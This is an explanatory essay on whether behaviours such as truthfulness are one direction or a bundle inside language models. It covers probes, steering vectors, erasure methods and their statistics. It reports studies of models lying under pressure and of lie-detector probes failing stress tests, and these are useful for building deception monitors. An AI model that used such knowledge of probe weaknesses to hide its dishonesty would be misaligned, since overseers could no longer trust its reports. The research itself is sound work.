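# Testing whether a behaviour such as truthfulness is one concept or a bundle inside a language model

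## What one concept or a bundle would mean inside a model

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. The resulting habits arise from this training, somewhere in billions of numbers, rather than from rules written into the program. People describe them with ordinary words such as truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers can look for these habits inside the network as directions in the space of its internal states, and push the states along those directions to change what the model writes.

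Research on a behaviour such as truthfulness usually starts from one word and looks for one direction in the model's activations. Experiments have to test whether the word corresponds to one thing inside the model. "Truthfulness" might correspond to a single internal quantity that plays a part wherever the truth of something is at issue. It might also be a bundle of separate patterns that share a name, with one for geography, another for arithmetic and a third for lies that please a user. In that case, a detector built on one pattern can miss the others.

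### From a sentence to a direction

The sentences "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" differ in one word, and only the first is true. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used this pair to find where in a model the difference between true and false appears.

A model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, which the next layer updates. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama 3.3 70B, the main model studied in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), an activation has 8,192 numbers. These numbers specify a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions, just as two numbers specify a point on a map.

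Marks and Tegmark gave a smaller model, LLaMA-2-13B, two statements already labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the Chicago sentence for it to label. They replaced its activations, one at a time, with those saved from a run on the Toronto sentence, and measured how far each replacement moved the model towards "TRUE". Three places mattered: the name of the city, the end of the statement (including its full stop), and the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. At the full stop, the model has processed the whole claim but does not yet have to produce a label, so Marks and Tegmark supposed that this activation encodes whether the claim is true.

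Subtracting the Chicago activation at the full stop from the Toronto one gives a difference vector, which points from the false sentence to the true one. A single difference vector is a poor guide to truth because it also contains everything else that distinguishes Toronto from Chicago. Researchers therefore usually average over many pairs, so that the differences between particular cities roughly cancel. When every true example has a false partner, this average equals the mean activation of the true sentences minus the mean activation of the false ones, which is called the difference of means. It is one way to find a direction, a vector in activation space along which some property of the text or of the model's behaviour varies.

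Any two sets of activations have a difference of means, whether the differences between individual pairs point the same way or scatter widely. Finding a "truth direction" this way therefore doesn't show whether the model represents truthfulness as one concept or a bundle.

A direction has two main uses, the first of which is reading activations with a probe. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that multiplies the numbers in an activation by a set of weights and adds up the results. A high score means "true" and a low score means "false". The weights can be the difference of means, or an algorithm such as logistic regression can choose them to separate the training examples as well as possible. Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also look at transfer,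 which is how well a probe trained on one domain (a subset of cases, such as statements about cities) works on another without retraining. Marks and Tegmark found that, in their two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") classified statements about the meaning of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy.

The other use is control. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs. Marks and Tegmark scaled theirs to move the average false statement to the average true one. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true statements TRUE. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from the city sentences scored 0.77 on Spanish translations, and 0.90 when used to steer from true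 to false. The logistic-regression direction from the same sentences scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although the two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well, so a direction that classifies statements well may not be effective for steering.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a model trained only to predict text could form a truth direction. If true statements in the training text tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model can predict later claims better by registering whether the earlier ones were true. The paper's one-layer toy model memorised facts within a few training steps, but linearly separated true from false only much later. This explains how a truth direction can form, but not how many a large model forms. Ying and colleagues treat it as an open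 question whether the account extends to many kinds of fact at once.

### Three things called truthfulness

Experiments on "truthfulness" have measured at least three different properties. One is whether a statement is true, regardless of who produced it. Another is whether the model's own answer is correct. A third is whether the model intends to mislead.

Marks and Tegmark studied only the truth of statements and listed what they left out. In their scheme, a question followed by just the answer "France" has no truth value. They also did not study cases where the model says something false, such as that Paris is in Egypt, because the user asked for a wrong answer.

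Separating wrong answers from lies requires some notion of what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) call a model inaccurate when its belief is false, and say it lies when it makes a statement that contradicts its belief in order to get the listener to accept that statement. A model can therefore be wrong and honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a man whose paranoia convinces him of a bribe that never took place. His claims based on this belief are honest, because he believes them, but they are not truthful.

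The definitions of lying differ slightly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) treats lies as a subset of untruths and requires that the speaker know the correct answer. A model with a mistaken belief might try to deceive by asserting the opposite, and so say something true by accident. This counts as a lie under Ren and colleagues' definition but not under the narrower one.

"Belief" also needs a working definition, since researchers cannot simply read a model's opinions from its internals. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no operational meaning where researchers have no insight into what a system assesses to be true. Ren and colleagues first give the model a task that telling the truth would hinder, such as working on a press statement, and record what it asserts. They then ask it about the same matter three times without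 pressure, adding two indirect questions if the matter has a yes-or-no answer. They treat a consistent answer as the model's belief and compare the assertion with it.

Researchers differ on whether a model lies when it says something false in role-play, such as denying that the Earth is round after a user tells it to be a flat-earther. Ren and colleagues left obvious role-play out of their benchmark because it may not bring out genuine deceit. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count such a denial as a lie because it contradicts what the same model says in its ordinary assistant role when it has no incentive to lie. They admit that it is not a clear example of deception, but they include it because the user sees the same falsehood whatever the model's internal reason for producing it. Two probes trained under different definitions of lying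 could therefore give different results for the flat-earther, and each result could be correct under its own definition.

Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025, so the figures are out of date as a description of current AI, but they show that accuracy and honesty need not move together in models' behaviour.

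In most training data for probes, however, the meanings coincide. When a model answers a simple question, its answer is normally correct, matches what the model represents as true, and isn't meant to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a probe fitted only on cases where the model answers truthfully cannot distinguish the correct answer from whatever the model is about to output. Its score on similar data will look the same whichever it has learned. So when a probe fails in a new domain, truthfulness may be fragmented inside the model, or the probe may have been detecting a different property from the start. Von Klinski and colleagues built tests in which truth conflicts with properties that usually accompany it, such as obedience to an instruction, and each of the eight earlier probes they examined failed at least one test.

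### Four senses of unity

Suppose the meaning is fixed, and a researcher asks only about, say, lies. A behaviour is unified if its domains share one internal direction or mechanism, and fragmented if they have separate ones. In practice people check this in four ways, which amount to four different senses of the claim:

- Shared reading: one probe tells positive from negative examples in every domain.
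- Aligned directions: the directions found separately in each domain point nearly the same way.
- Shared control: one intervention, such as adding a single steering vector, changes the behaviour in every domain.
- Joint variation: the forms of the behaviour rise and fall together, so that a model which tells fewer lies of one kind also tells fewer of the others.

These meanings of "one concept" don't always agree. For example, shared reading is possible without aligned directions. Suppose truth moves activations along one axis in domain A and along a perpendicular axis in domain B. A probe that adds the coordinates on both axes will read truth in both domains, provided that activations vary little along the B axis in domain A and along the A axis in domain B. Its success would show that one set of weights works in both domains, which is less than most people mean by "one concept".

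Ying and colleagues found a real case that roughly fits this pattern. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of true and false statements did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) on lies in which the model changed its answer to suit the user. A joint probe, trained on several domains together, did well on all of them. Truthfulness therefore looks fragmented if we test only transfer between domains, but unified if we test only the joint probe.

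Reading truth from a model and controlling its answers also gave different results. When Ying and colleagues steered the smaller Llama 3.1 8B along a general truth direction, the model's preference for correct over incorrect answers fell by an average of 0.07 on a logarithmic scale. Directions specific to single domains raised it by an average of 0.05. These effects are small, and the test consisted of factual questions, which suits directions drawn from factual data. Still, one explanation they offer, which is close to the two-axis example, is that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and only the specific ones may help produce the answer.

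Joint variation is the loosest of the four, because it concerns only the model's outward behaviour. Two separate mechanisms can vary together if the same training strengthens both, and behaviour produced by a single mechanism can seem inconsistent if each situation adds other influences.

Psychologists ran into this last difficulty when testing children. In 1928 Hartshorne and May published the results of 33 behavioural tests of honesty, altruism and self-control on 10,865 schoolchildren, in class, at home, at play and in athletics. *Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge* (Croom, 2015) reports that the correlation between any two tests averaged only about 0.20, and that some philosophers later took this as evidence that general traits such as honesty do not exist. Croom objects that a single test is noisy. Combining the tests into batteries raised the correlations to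 between 0.50 and 0.60, and later analyses, including Burton's in 1963, suggested that children behave more consistently than Hartshorne and May had concluded. Noise in measurements of a model's activations can likewise make one concept look like two.

### Which models the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence comes from linear methods applied to open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the trained weights, so outsiders can read and alter the activations. Marks and Tegmark used the LLaMA-2 family, Ying and colleagues used Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, and von Klinski and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B and two of Google's Gemma models. All of these are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

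The gap could matter because the geometry changes with model size. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, the statements "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions, while in the 70B model of the same family they separated along a common one. A behaviour that is a bundle in a small model may therefore be a single concept in a larger one, but we can't tell from this one comparison what happens at the scale of today's best systems. The restriction to linear methods leaves another gap, because a linear probe detects only what varies along straight lines in activation space. Two domains that appear separate under the probe could still share a nonlinear mechanism.

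## The four tests on a constructed example

Researchers mainly use four tests to decide whether a behaviour is one concept or several. They measure how widely the difference vectors of single examples spread, whether those vectors form clusters, how many dimensions they occupy (the rank of their subspace), and whether a probe trained on one domain transfers to another. We can check whether these tests give the right answer on artificial data, whose structure we choose, but not on a real model, because nobody knows in advance how many directions it uses for truthfulness. Two artificial behaviours, one unified and one fragmented, are enough to show that the tests can disagree, and why.

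### Equal spread from different structures

Suppose each behaviour has 200 examples, and each example gives one difference vector with 8,192 dimensions, the size of an activation in Llama 3.3 70B. In the unified behaviour, every difference vector is the same vector u, of length 1, plus a random noise vector of squared length 3 that differs from example to example. In the fragmented behaviour, the difference vectors have length 1 and no noise, and 50 of them point along each of four directions at right angles to each other.

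The usual measure of spread is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) averages the cosine between each difference vector and the mean of the set, which serves as the steering vector. Another option is to average the cosines over all pairs.

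Two random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, so for the unified behaviour the noise is nearly perpendicular to u. By Pythagoras, the squared length of a difference vector is 1 + 3 = 4, so its length is 2. Two examples have only u in common, so their dot product is 1 and their cosine is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25. Averaging over 200 examples removes nearly all the noise and leaves u as the mean vector. Each example has a dot product of 1 with u, so its cosine with the mean is 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5.

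For the fragmented behaviour, two randomly chosen vectors point in the same direction about a quarter of the time and then have a cosine of 1. Otherwise their cosine is 0, so the average is again 0.25. The mean vector has a component of 0.25 along each of the four directions, so its length is √(4 × 1/16) = 0.5. Each example's dot product with the mean vector is 0.25, so their cosine is 0.25/(1 × 0.5) = 0.5.

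Spread alone therefore cannot distinguish the two behaviours. The same is true with K perpendicular directions instead of four. Without noise, they give the same average cosines as one direction with noise of squared length K − 1, namely 1/K between pairs and 1/√K with the mean. Reporting both measures doesn't help, because for vectors of equal length the average pairwise cosine (including each vector's cosine with itself) is the square of the average cosine with the mean.

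Spread also depends on how the researcher pairs positive and negative examples. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out, changing the pairing changes the individual cosines but not the mean vector. Badly matched pairs add noise and can make a unified behaviour look scattered.

### Clusters and dimensions

The 200 vectors form 19,900 pairs. The distribution of their cosines distinguishes the two behaviours, although the average does not. In the unified behaviour, all the cosines are close to 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. In the fragmented behaviour, 4,900 pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other 15,000 have a cosine of 0.

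A clustering algorithm finds such groups without domain labels. K-means, a common choice, places a chosen number of centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors and repeats until nothing changes. The usual measure of fit is the remaining scatter, which is the sum of the squared distances from the vectors to their centres. For the fragmented behaviour, the scatter falls from 150 with one cluster to 100 with two, 50 with three and 0 with four. For the unified behaviour, going from one cluster to four removes only about 2% of the scatter. K-means returns four clusters for either behaviour when set to four, so the clusters alone are not evidence that a behaviour is fragmented.

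The rank test stacks the difference vectors as the rows of a table and applies a singular value decomposition. This finds the direction along which the vectors have the most total squared length, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. The square of each singular value is the total squared length along its direction. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) defines effective rank as the smallest number of these directions whose squared singular values add up to a chosen share of the total, for example 95%.

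The fragmented behaviour has four squared singular values of 50 and no others, so its effective rank at 95% is 4. The unified behaviour has one squared singular value of about 203, which correctly indicates one shared direction, and 199 small ones between roughly 2 and 4. Its effective rank at 95% is still more than 180, because noise makes up three quarters of the total and is spread over all the remaining dimensions. By this measure, the unified behaviour would be far more complicated than the fragmented one.

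Averaging the examples within each domain before computing the rank solves most of this problem. Each behaviour's 200 examples are split into four domains of 50, and each domain of the fragmented behaviour has its own direction. In the unified behaviour, averaging reduces the squared length of the noise from 3 to 3/50 = 0.06. The four mean vectors then have squared singular values of about 4.06, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06, and the first accounts for 96% of the total. The effective rank at 95% is therefore 1 for the unified behaviour and still 4 for the fragmented one.

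However, the domains have to match the real structure. If a researcher sorts the fragmented examples by topic, and every topic contains the four directions in equal parts, all the domain averages are the same and the behaviour looks unified. Clustering the individual vectors would still reveal the four groups.

The number of clusters or dimensions to accept depends on what the same procedure would find in data without the structure, because a score can be well above zero by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which compares the representations of whole networks, shows this for several popular similarity scores. Their value for unrelated data rises with the ratio of dimensions to examples. The paper corrects for this by shuffling the data, recomputing the score and using the result as the baseline.

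The gap statistic gives the number of clusters by comparing the real data with null data that have the same number of vectors, the same dimensions and the same amount of noise, but only one group. We run k-means on both and add clusters only while they remove clearly more scatter from the real data than from the null data. This gives one cluster for the unified behaviour, because a second cluster removes about 2% of the scatter from both datasets, and four for the fragmented behaviour. Parallel analysis gives the number of dimensions. We replace every difference vector with one of the same length in a random direction, and use the largest squared singular value of the result as a threshold. The threshold is about 5.3 for the unified behaviour and 1.3 for the fragmented one. One squared singular value of the real data exceeds it for the unified behaviour, and four do for the fragmented one.

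Random directions are too easy to beat as a null model for real activations, which vary much more along some directions than others. A stricter null model uses the differences between activations for pairs of examples with the same label and domain, such as two true statements about cities. These differences include the ordinary variation between sentences but no difference in truth.

### Transfer and the joint probe

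The transfer test uses activations, so the example needs positive and negative activations in each domain. Their noise has the same standard deviation in every direction and every domain. The separation d′ is the distance between the positive and negative means, divided by that standard deviation. If a probe's scores follow a normal distribution, its AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The √2 arises because AUROC compares two noisy scores, and their difference has √2 times the standard deviation of either. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation.

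With d′ = 4 in each domain, a probe along that domain's direction has an AUROC of Φ(2.83), or about 0.998. The results for other combinations of training and test data depend on the structure:

| Probe | One shared direction | Four orthogonal directions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on the same domain | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Trained on one domain, tested on another | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| Joint probe: trained on all four, tested on each | 0.998 | 0.92 |
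| Trained on three, tested on the fourth | 0.998 | 0.5 |

When two domains have orthogonal directions, a probe trained on the first performs at chance on the second, because the second domain's positive and negative examples differ only by noise along the first domain's direction.

The joint probe still does well in all four domains. By symmetry it weights the four directions equally, so its own direction is their sum, scaled to length 1. Each domain's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with that sum, which reduces the usable separation from 4 to 2. The noise stays the same, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92. For K orthogonal domains the formula is Φ(d′/√(2K)). A successful joint probe therefore doesn't prove that the domains share a direction. If the separation were 8, the joint probe would score 0.998 on all four domains even though they have no direction in common.

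The leave-one-domain-out test distinguishes one shared direction from four orthogonal ones, because when the directions are orthogonal, the sum of three has no component along the fourth. The score on the omitted domain stays at 0.998 with a shared direction and drops to 0.5 with orthogonal ones.

The result of exactly 0.5 depends on the assumption of equal noise in every direction, which makes the correlation between two probes' scores equal to the cosine between their directions. In real activations, the two values can differ widely. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) compares two directions that predict which of two answers people prefer, each learned from a different dataset. The cosine between them is 0.03, but their scores correlate at 0.61. Activations evidently vary together along the two directions, so a probe may transfer well between domains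 whose directions are almost perpendicular. Small samples add further uncertainty. With 32 positive and 32 negative test examples, the AUROC of a probe that has learned nothing useful has an expected value of 0.5 and a standard error of about 0.07, so a score of 0.6 is weak evidence of transfer.

A probe can also transfer well when the difference vectors are extremely spread out. Noise in all 8,192 dimensions lowers the average cosine between difference vectors, but only the noise along the probe's direction affects its scores. At d′ = 4, with independent noise in the two members of each pair, the noise in a difference vector has about 1,000 times the squared length of the signal. The average pairwise cosine is then about 0.001, but the probe still ranks 99.8% of positive–negative pairs correctly.

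### The cosine to expect from one direction measured twice

Researchers often estimate a direction in each of two domains and compute the cosine between the estimates. Noise keeps this cosine below 1 even if the true directions are identical, so it should be compared with the cosine between two estimates of the same direction from separate data. Varshney (2026) derives that value for the difference of means in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*.

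Let δ be the distance between the true class means, σ the standard deviation of the noise in each dimension and d the number of dimensions. An average over N examples has an error variance of σ²/N in each dimension. A difference between two such averages has an error variance of 2σ²/N per dimension, so the whole error vector has a squared length of 2dσ²/N. As in the unified behaviour above, the errors of two independent estimates are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true direction. The dot product of the estimates is then about δ², and the squared length of each is about δ² + 2dσ²/N. Their cosine is approximately

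δ² / (δ² + 2dσ²/N).

The quantity k is n × (δ/σ)²/d, the number of examples per class times the squared separation, divided by the dimension. For the split-half reference, a researcher splits the n examples per class into two halves, so N is n/2 and the expected cosine is 1/(1 + 4/k). Two domains with n examples per class each provide full samples, so N is n and the expected cosine is 1/(1 + 2/k). The expression 2c/(1 + c) converts a measured split-half cosine c to its full-sample value.

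The expected cosine depends strongly on the separation between the class means. With 32 examples per class and means that differ by 0.2 standard deviations per dimension (δ/σ = 0.2√d), k is 32 × 0.04 = 1.28, and two full-sample estimates of the same direction have an expected cosine of only 0.39. If the means differ by 0.84 standard deviations per dimension, k is 22.6 and the expected cosine is 0.92. An observed cosine of 0.35 between two domains would therefore suggest almost complete agreement in the first case and substantial disagreement in the second. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, dividing the observed cosine by the expected one gives a rough estimate of the cosine between the true directions, which is 0.9 in the first case and 0.38 in the second.

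The figure of 0.84 comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Varshney compared harmful with harmless prompts in this model, using 256 per class, and found separations of 0.84 to 1.56 standard deviations per dimension, depending on the layer. The measured split-half cosines ranged from 0.979 to 0.994 and matched the formula to within 0.001. These separations come from one model and one contrast, and subtler behaviours may well have smaller ones.

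With a reference that high, even a cosine of 0.96 can indicate a real change. Varshney rounded the same model's weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, and used 89 prompts per class to recompute the direction for refusing harmful requests. Its cosine with the original direction was 0.965. Within the rounded model, directions computed from split halves of the prompts had a cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so noise in the estimate does not account for the lower cosine with the original direction.

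The reference can also show that two supposedly different directions are hardly distinguishable. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) builds directions for emotions in a speech model from one half of ten speakers and compares them with directions from the other half. The "angry" direction has a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with "surprise", while "happy" has 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with "surprise". Gaps of 0.05 and 0.01 are little evidence that either direction differs from "surprise", even though a cosine of about 0.60 would suggest related but separate emotions if it were compared with a maximum of 1. By contrast, the cosine of "sad" with itself is 0.58 higher than its highest cosine with another emotion.

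A cosine near the reference does not show what the shared direction means, so a researcher also needs a prediction about transfer. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify patients' diabetes risk. The prompt stated either how many times worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. One direction captured an increase from 2 to 20 in the cost of a missed case, and another captured the same increase for a false alarm. If the model represented what the costs meant for the decision, the two increases should move it in opposite ways, because a higher cost for misses favours the answer "high risk" and a higher cost for false alarms favours "low". Both should move it the same way if it only registered a larger number. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine between the two directions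 stayed close to its ceiling through the first 30 layers and then declined to about 0.8. Each direction, applied to the other kind of prompt without retraining, ranked the larger number higher with an AUROC between 0.65 and 1.00, and the ranking never reversed. Most of what the two directions shared seems to have been the size of the number rather than what the costs meant for the decision.

### How a shared comparison set creates unity

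The correction above assumed independent errors, and a common experimental shortcut violates this assumption. A researcher may compare every domain with the same negative set instead of collecting matched negative examples for each domain. Let a and b be the means of two domains and c the mean of the shared set, and suppose that all three are the same distance apart. The difference vectors a − c and b − c are then two sides of an equilateral triangle. They meet at 60 degrees, so their cosine is 0.5.

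In this arrangement, a and b are no more similar to each other than either is to c. Three random samples of equal size from a single population also have roughly equidistant means in a space with many dimensions, so even meaningless groups give a cosine of about 0.5. In that case the similarity comes from sampling error in c, and a separate negative sample for each domain removes it. If the populations themselves are equidistant, new negatives from the same source don't help, and each domain needs its own negatives that match its positives in everything except the behaviour.

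This affects how to read Shah and colleagues' result for harmful requests. They trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each category of harm, such as employment scams or weapons. Every probe used the same ten safe prompts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. In every layer but one, the 55 probe directions had an effective rank of 1 at 95%. Equal distances alone can't produce this result, because 55 categories equidistant from each other and from the safe set would put only 51% of the total into the first dimension and need 50 dimensions to reach 95%. A rank of 1 requires an average cosine of about 0.95 between the directions. A common direction for harmfulness would explain that, but so would any other consistent difference between the harmful questions and the Alpaca prompts, such as format or usual topics. Matched safe prompts for each category could separate these explanations.

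Cosines between average activations, rather than between differences, have a similar problem because all the averages are measured from the same origin. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that subtracting the overall mean from all activations reduced the average cosine between cluster centres in a small language model from 0.36 to 0.002. Building two directions from the same material can also make them look more similar. In the speech model, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers' voices to build both directions.

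### Counting directions by erasing them

Another way to count a behaviour's directions is to remove them until no linear probe can detect the behaviour. This is called concept erasure, and two well-known methods for it give very different counts.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a form of repeated probing. INLP trains a linear classifier, removes the component of every vector along the classifier's direction, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats this until no classifier does better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to gender in word embeddings, which represent single words as vectors. After 35 rounds, a classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. For short biographies represented by BERT, an early language model, they used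 300 classifiers. They concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions", which sounds like extreme fragmentation.

*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, proves that removing one dimension is enough to stop linear probes from predicting any yes-or-no label better than a constant guess. Linear probes do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation. With the usual convex loss functions, a probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If the means coincide, the probe therefore does no better than one that gives the same output for every input. Two classes have only one difference of means, so removing one dimension can make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does this while changing the activations as little as possible. For a label with k classes, it needs to remove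 at most k − 1 dimensions. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common class.

INLP finds extra directions because its classifiers' directions differ from the difference of means. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain this for the support vector machine, the classifier in Ravfogel and colleagues' word experiment. Its direction depends mostly on the outlying points near the boundary between the classes. Removing that direction leaves part of the difference of means in place, and the next classifier finds it. Suppose d′ is 4 and the classifier's direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the difference of means. Removing it leaves √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44 of the separation, or 1.74, and a new probe can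 still reach an AUROC of 0.89. On the gender task, Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed only one projection along the difference of means to match 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. We should therefore expect INLP to take many rounds even for a unified behaviour.

Used to count directions, LEACE errs the other way and gives too low a number. It removes only one dimension for any yes-or-no label, even for the fragmented behaviour, where that dimension is the sum of the four domain directions. A probe trained on the pooled data can then do no better than guess. But each domain's direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with the sum, so it keeps √(1 − 0.25) = 0.87 of its length. With d′ = 4, a new probe trained within a single domain still has an AUROC of 0.993.

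Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed that gender might be unreadable across all the biographies but readable among the nurses, so they trained each round's classifier on one profession at a time. Ying and colleagues later used a stratified form of INLP to separate general from domain-specific truth directions. A paper by He and colleagues gave the exact condition for two groups. After LEACE, the label remains linearly readable in at least one group whenever the two groups' difference vectors are not parallel. They tested the problem on chest X-rays, where the label was the presence of a chest tube and the groups were patients with and without a collapsed lung. After erasure, the chest tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attack on the pooled data did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which would normally suggest that the label was safe.

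An eraser has to remove every domain's difference vector to hide a label in every domain. The number of dimensions this takes is the rank of the set of vectors, which is 1 for the unified behaviour and 4 for the fragmented one. The rank is a better count than the number of INLP rounds or the single dimension that LEACE removes from pooled data. Noise makes any set of estimated vectors differ, so the count should include only dimensions that exceed the null model. The count also can't exceed the number of domains, so this experiment can reveal at most four directions even if the behaviour has more.

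## Assistant behaviours: scattered difference vectors and uneven steering

Researchers have measured how widely difference vectors spread for several dozen behaviours of chat assistants, such as accepting changes to their goals or preferring quick rewards. They wanted to explain why a steering vector usually shifts a model's answers the right way on average but pushes many individual answers the wrong way. Perhaps some of these behaviours are bundles, so no single vector suits all their examples. The measurements fit that explanation, but they also fit others, including one that concerns only the format of the questions.

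### Vectors that backfire

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 datasets. Most came from the Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of questions that a language model generated to test other models' personality, opinions and potentially dangerous inclinations. Each question has two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour being tested. For example, a question about short-sightedness offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week.

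For each question, Tan and colleagues ran the model twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour already filled in and once with the other letter. Subtracting the second run's activations at the letter from the first's gave a difference vector, and averaging these vectors over many questions gave the steering vector. They then added the steering vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, while the model answered new questions. At each strength they recorded how much higher the model's logit (the score it converts into a probability) was for the behaviour's letter than for the other letter. Steering works on a question if this gap grows as the strength increases, and backfires if the gap shrinks.

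For every behaviour, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on some questions, and for several behaviours this happened on almost half of them. The distribution of effects also differed between behaviours that steer well and those that steer badly. Steering was effective on corrigible-neutral-HHH, a dataset that tests whether the model accepts a new goal no better or worse than its old one, and the effects formed a single peak. On myopic-reward, which tests for short-sightedness, the median effect was small, and the effects formed two groups, one on either side of the median. In some datasets like this, steering had the opposite effect to the one intended in one of the two groups.

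Tan and colleagues suggested that each behaviour they could not steer might correspond to several separate behaviours inside the model. Alternatively, the datasets might be too small or poorly made, or the model might not represent these behaviours linearly. They did not test these explanations, but they did rule out a poor choice of layer. When they searched again on the worst datasets, the best layer was almost always the one they had already used.

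Behaviours that are hard to steer in one model tend to be hard to steer in another. Across datasets, the rank correlation between steerability in Llama-2-7B-Chat and in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat was 0.77, although the two models differ in size, architecture and training data. The cause of the difficulty must therefore lie mostly in the questions, or in something that both models learned.

### Agreement predicts steering

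Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the difference vectors. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 of the multiple-choice datasets, computing each behaviour's steering vector from 250 questions and testing it on 500 others. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes the same experiments at greater length.

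Steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions for behaviours whose difference vectors had a higher average cosine similarity with the steering vector. Both correlations were statistically significant. The difference vectors mostly pointed the same way as the steering vector for the six most steerable behaviours, but were more scattered for the six least steerable, with some perpendicular to it.

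The lengths of the vectors indicate how scattered the differences are. A typical difference vector was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable, because the differences cancelled when averaged. If a behaviour's difference vectors have similar lengths, as they did here, their average cosine with the steering vector is the inverse of this ratio. It is therefore about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least. Even the behaviours that steer best are as scattered as the constructed example, in which one noisy concept and four clean ones both gave an average cosine of 0.5.

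Braun and colleagues also found that steering works better for behaviours whose positive and negative activations are clearly separated. They projected the two sets onto the line through their means and computed the separation d′ along it. The sets overlapped for behaviours that steer badly. This makes sense, because the steering vector moves every activation by the same amount along this line, and if the sets overlap, an activation's position on it is a poor guide to which answer it goes with.

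Braun's thesis also reports that logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis found directions that separated positive from negative activations, even for a less steerable behaviour. The model may therefore represent the behaviour clearly, but in a direction that the difference of means misses. However, Braun fitted and evaluated these classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 dimensions. When there are fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling, including a random one. The classifiers would need to be tested on new examples to show whether the separation is real.

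### Seven ways to ask for the same behaviour

Better training prompts might give a better vector, so Braun and colleagues compared seven types. These combined three elements: the filled-in answer letter that Tan and colleagues had used, an instruction before the question that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and five worked examples that showed or avoided it. Every type had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of all test questions, depending on the prompt type. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

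The seven types produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosines between pairs ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain the low values, because repeated estimates from 200 to 500 examples of a single type had cosines above 0.99 with each other. Yet the vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, with correlations across datasets often above 0.8. They agreed much less on individual questions. The vector from five worked examples correlated negatively with many of the others, so it tended to help on questions where they did not.

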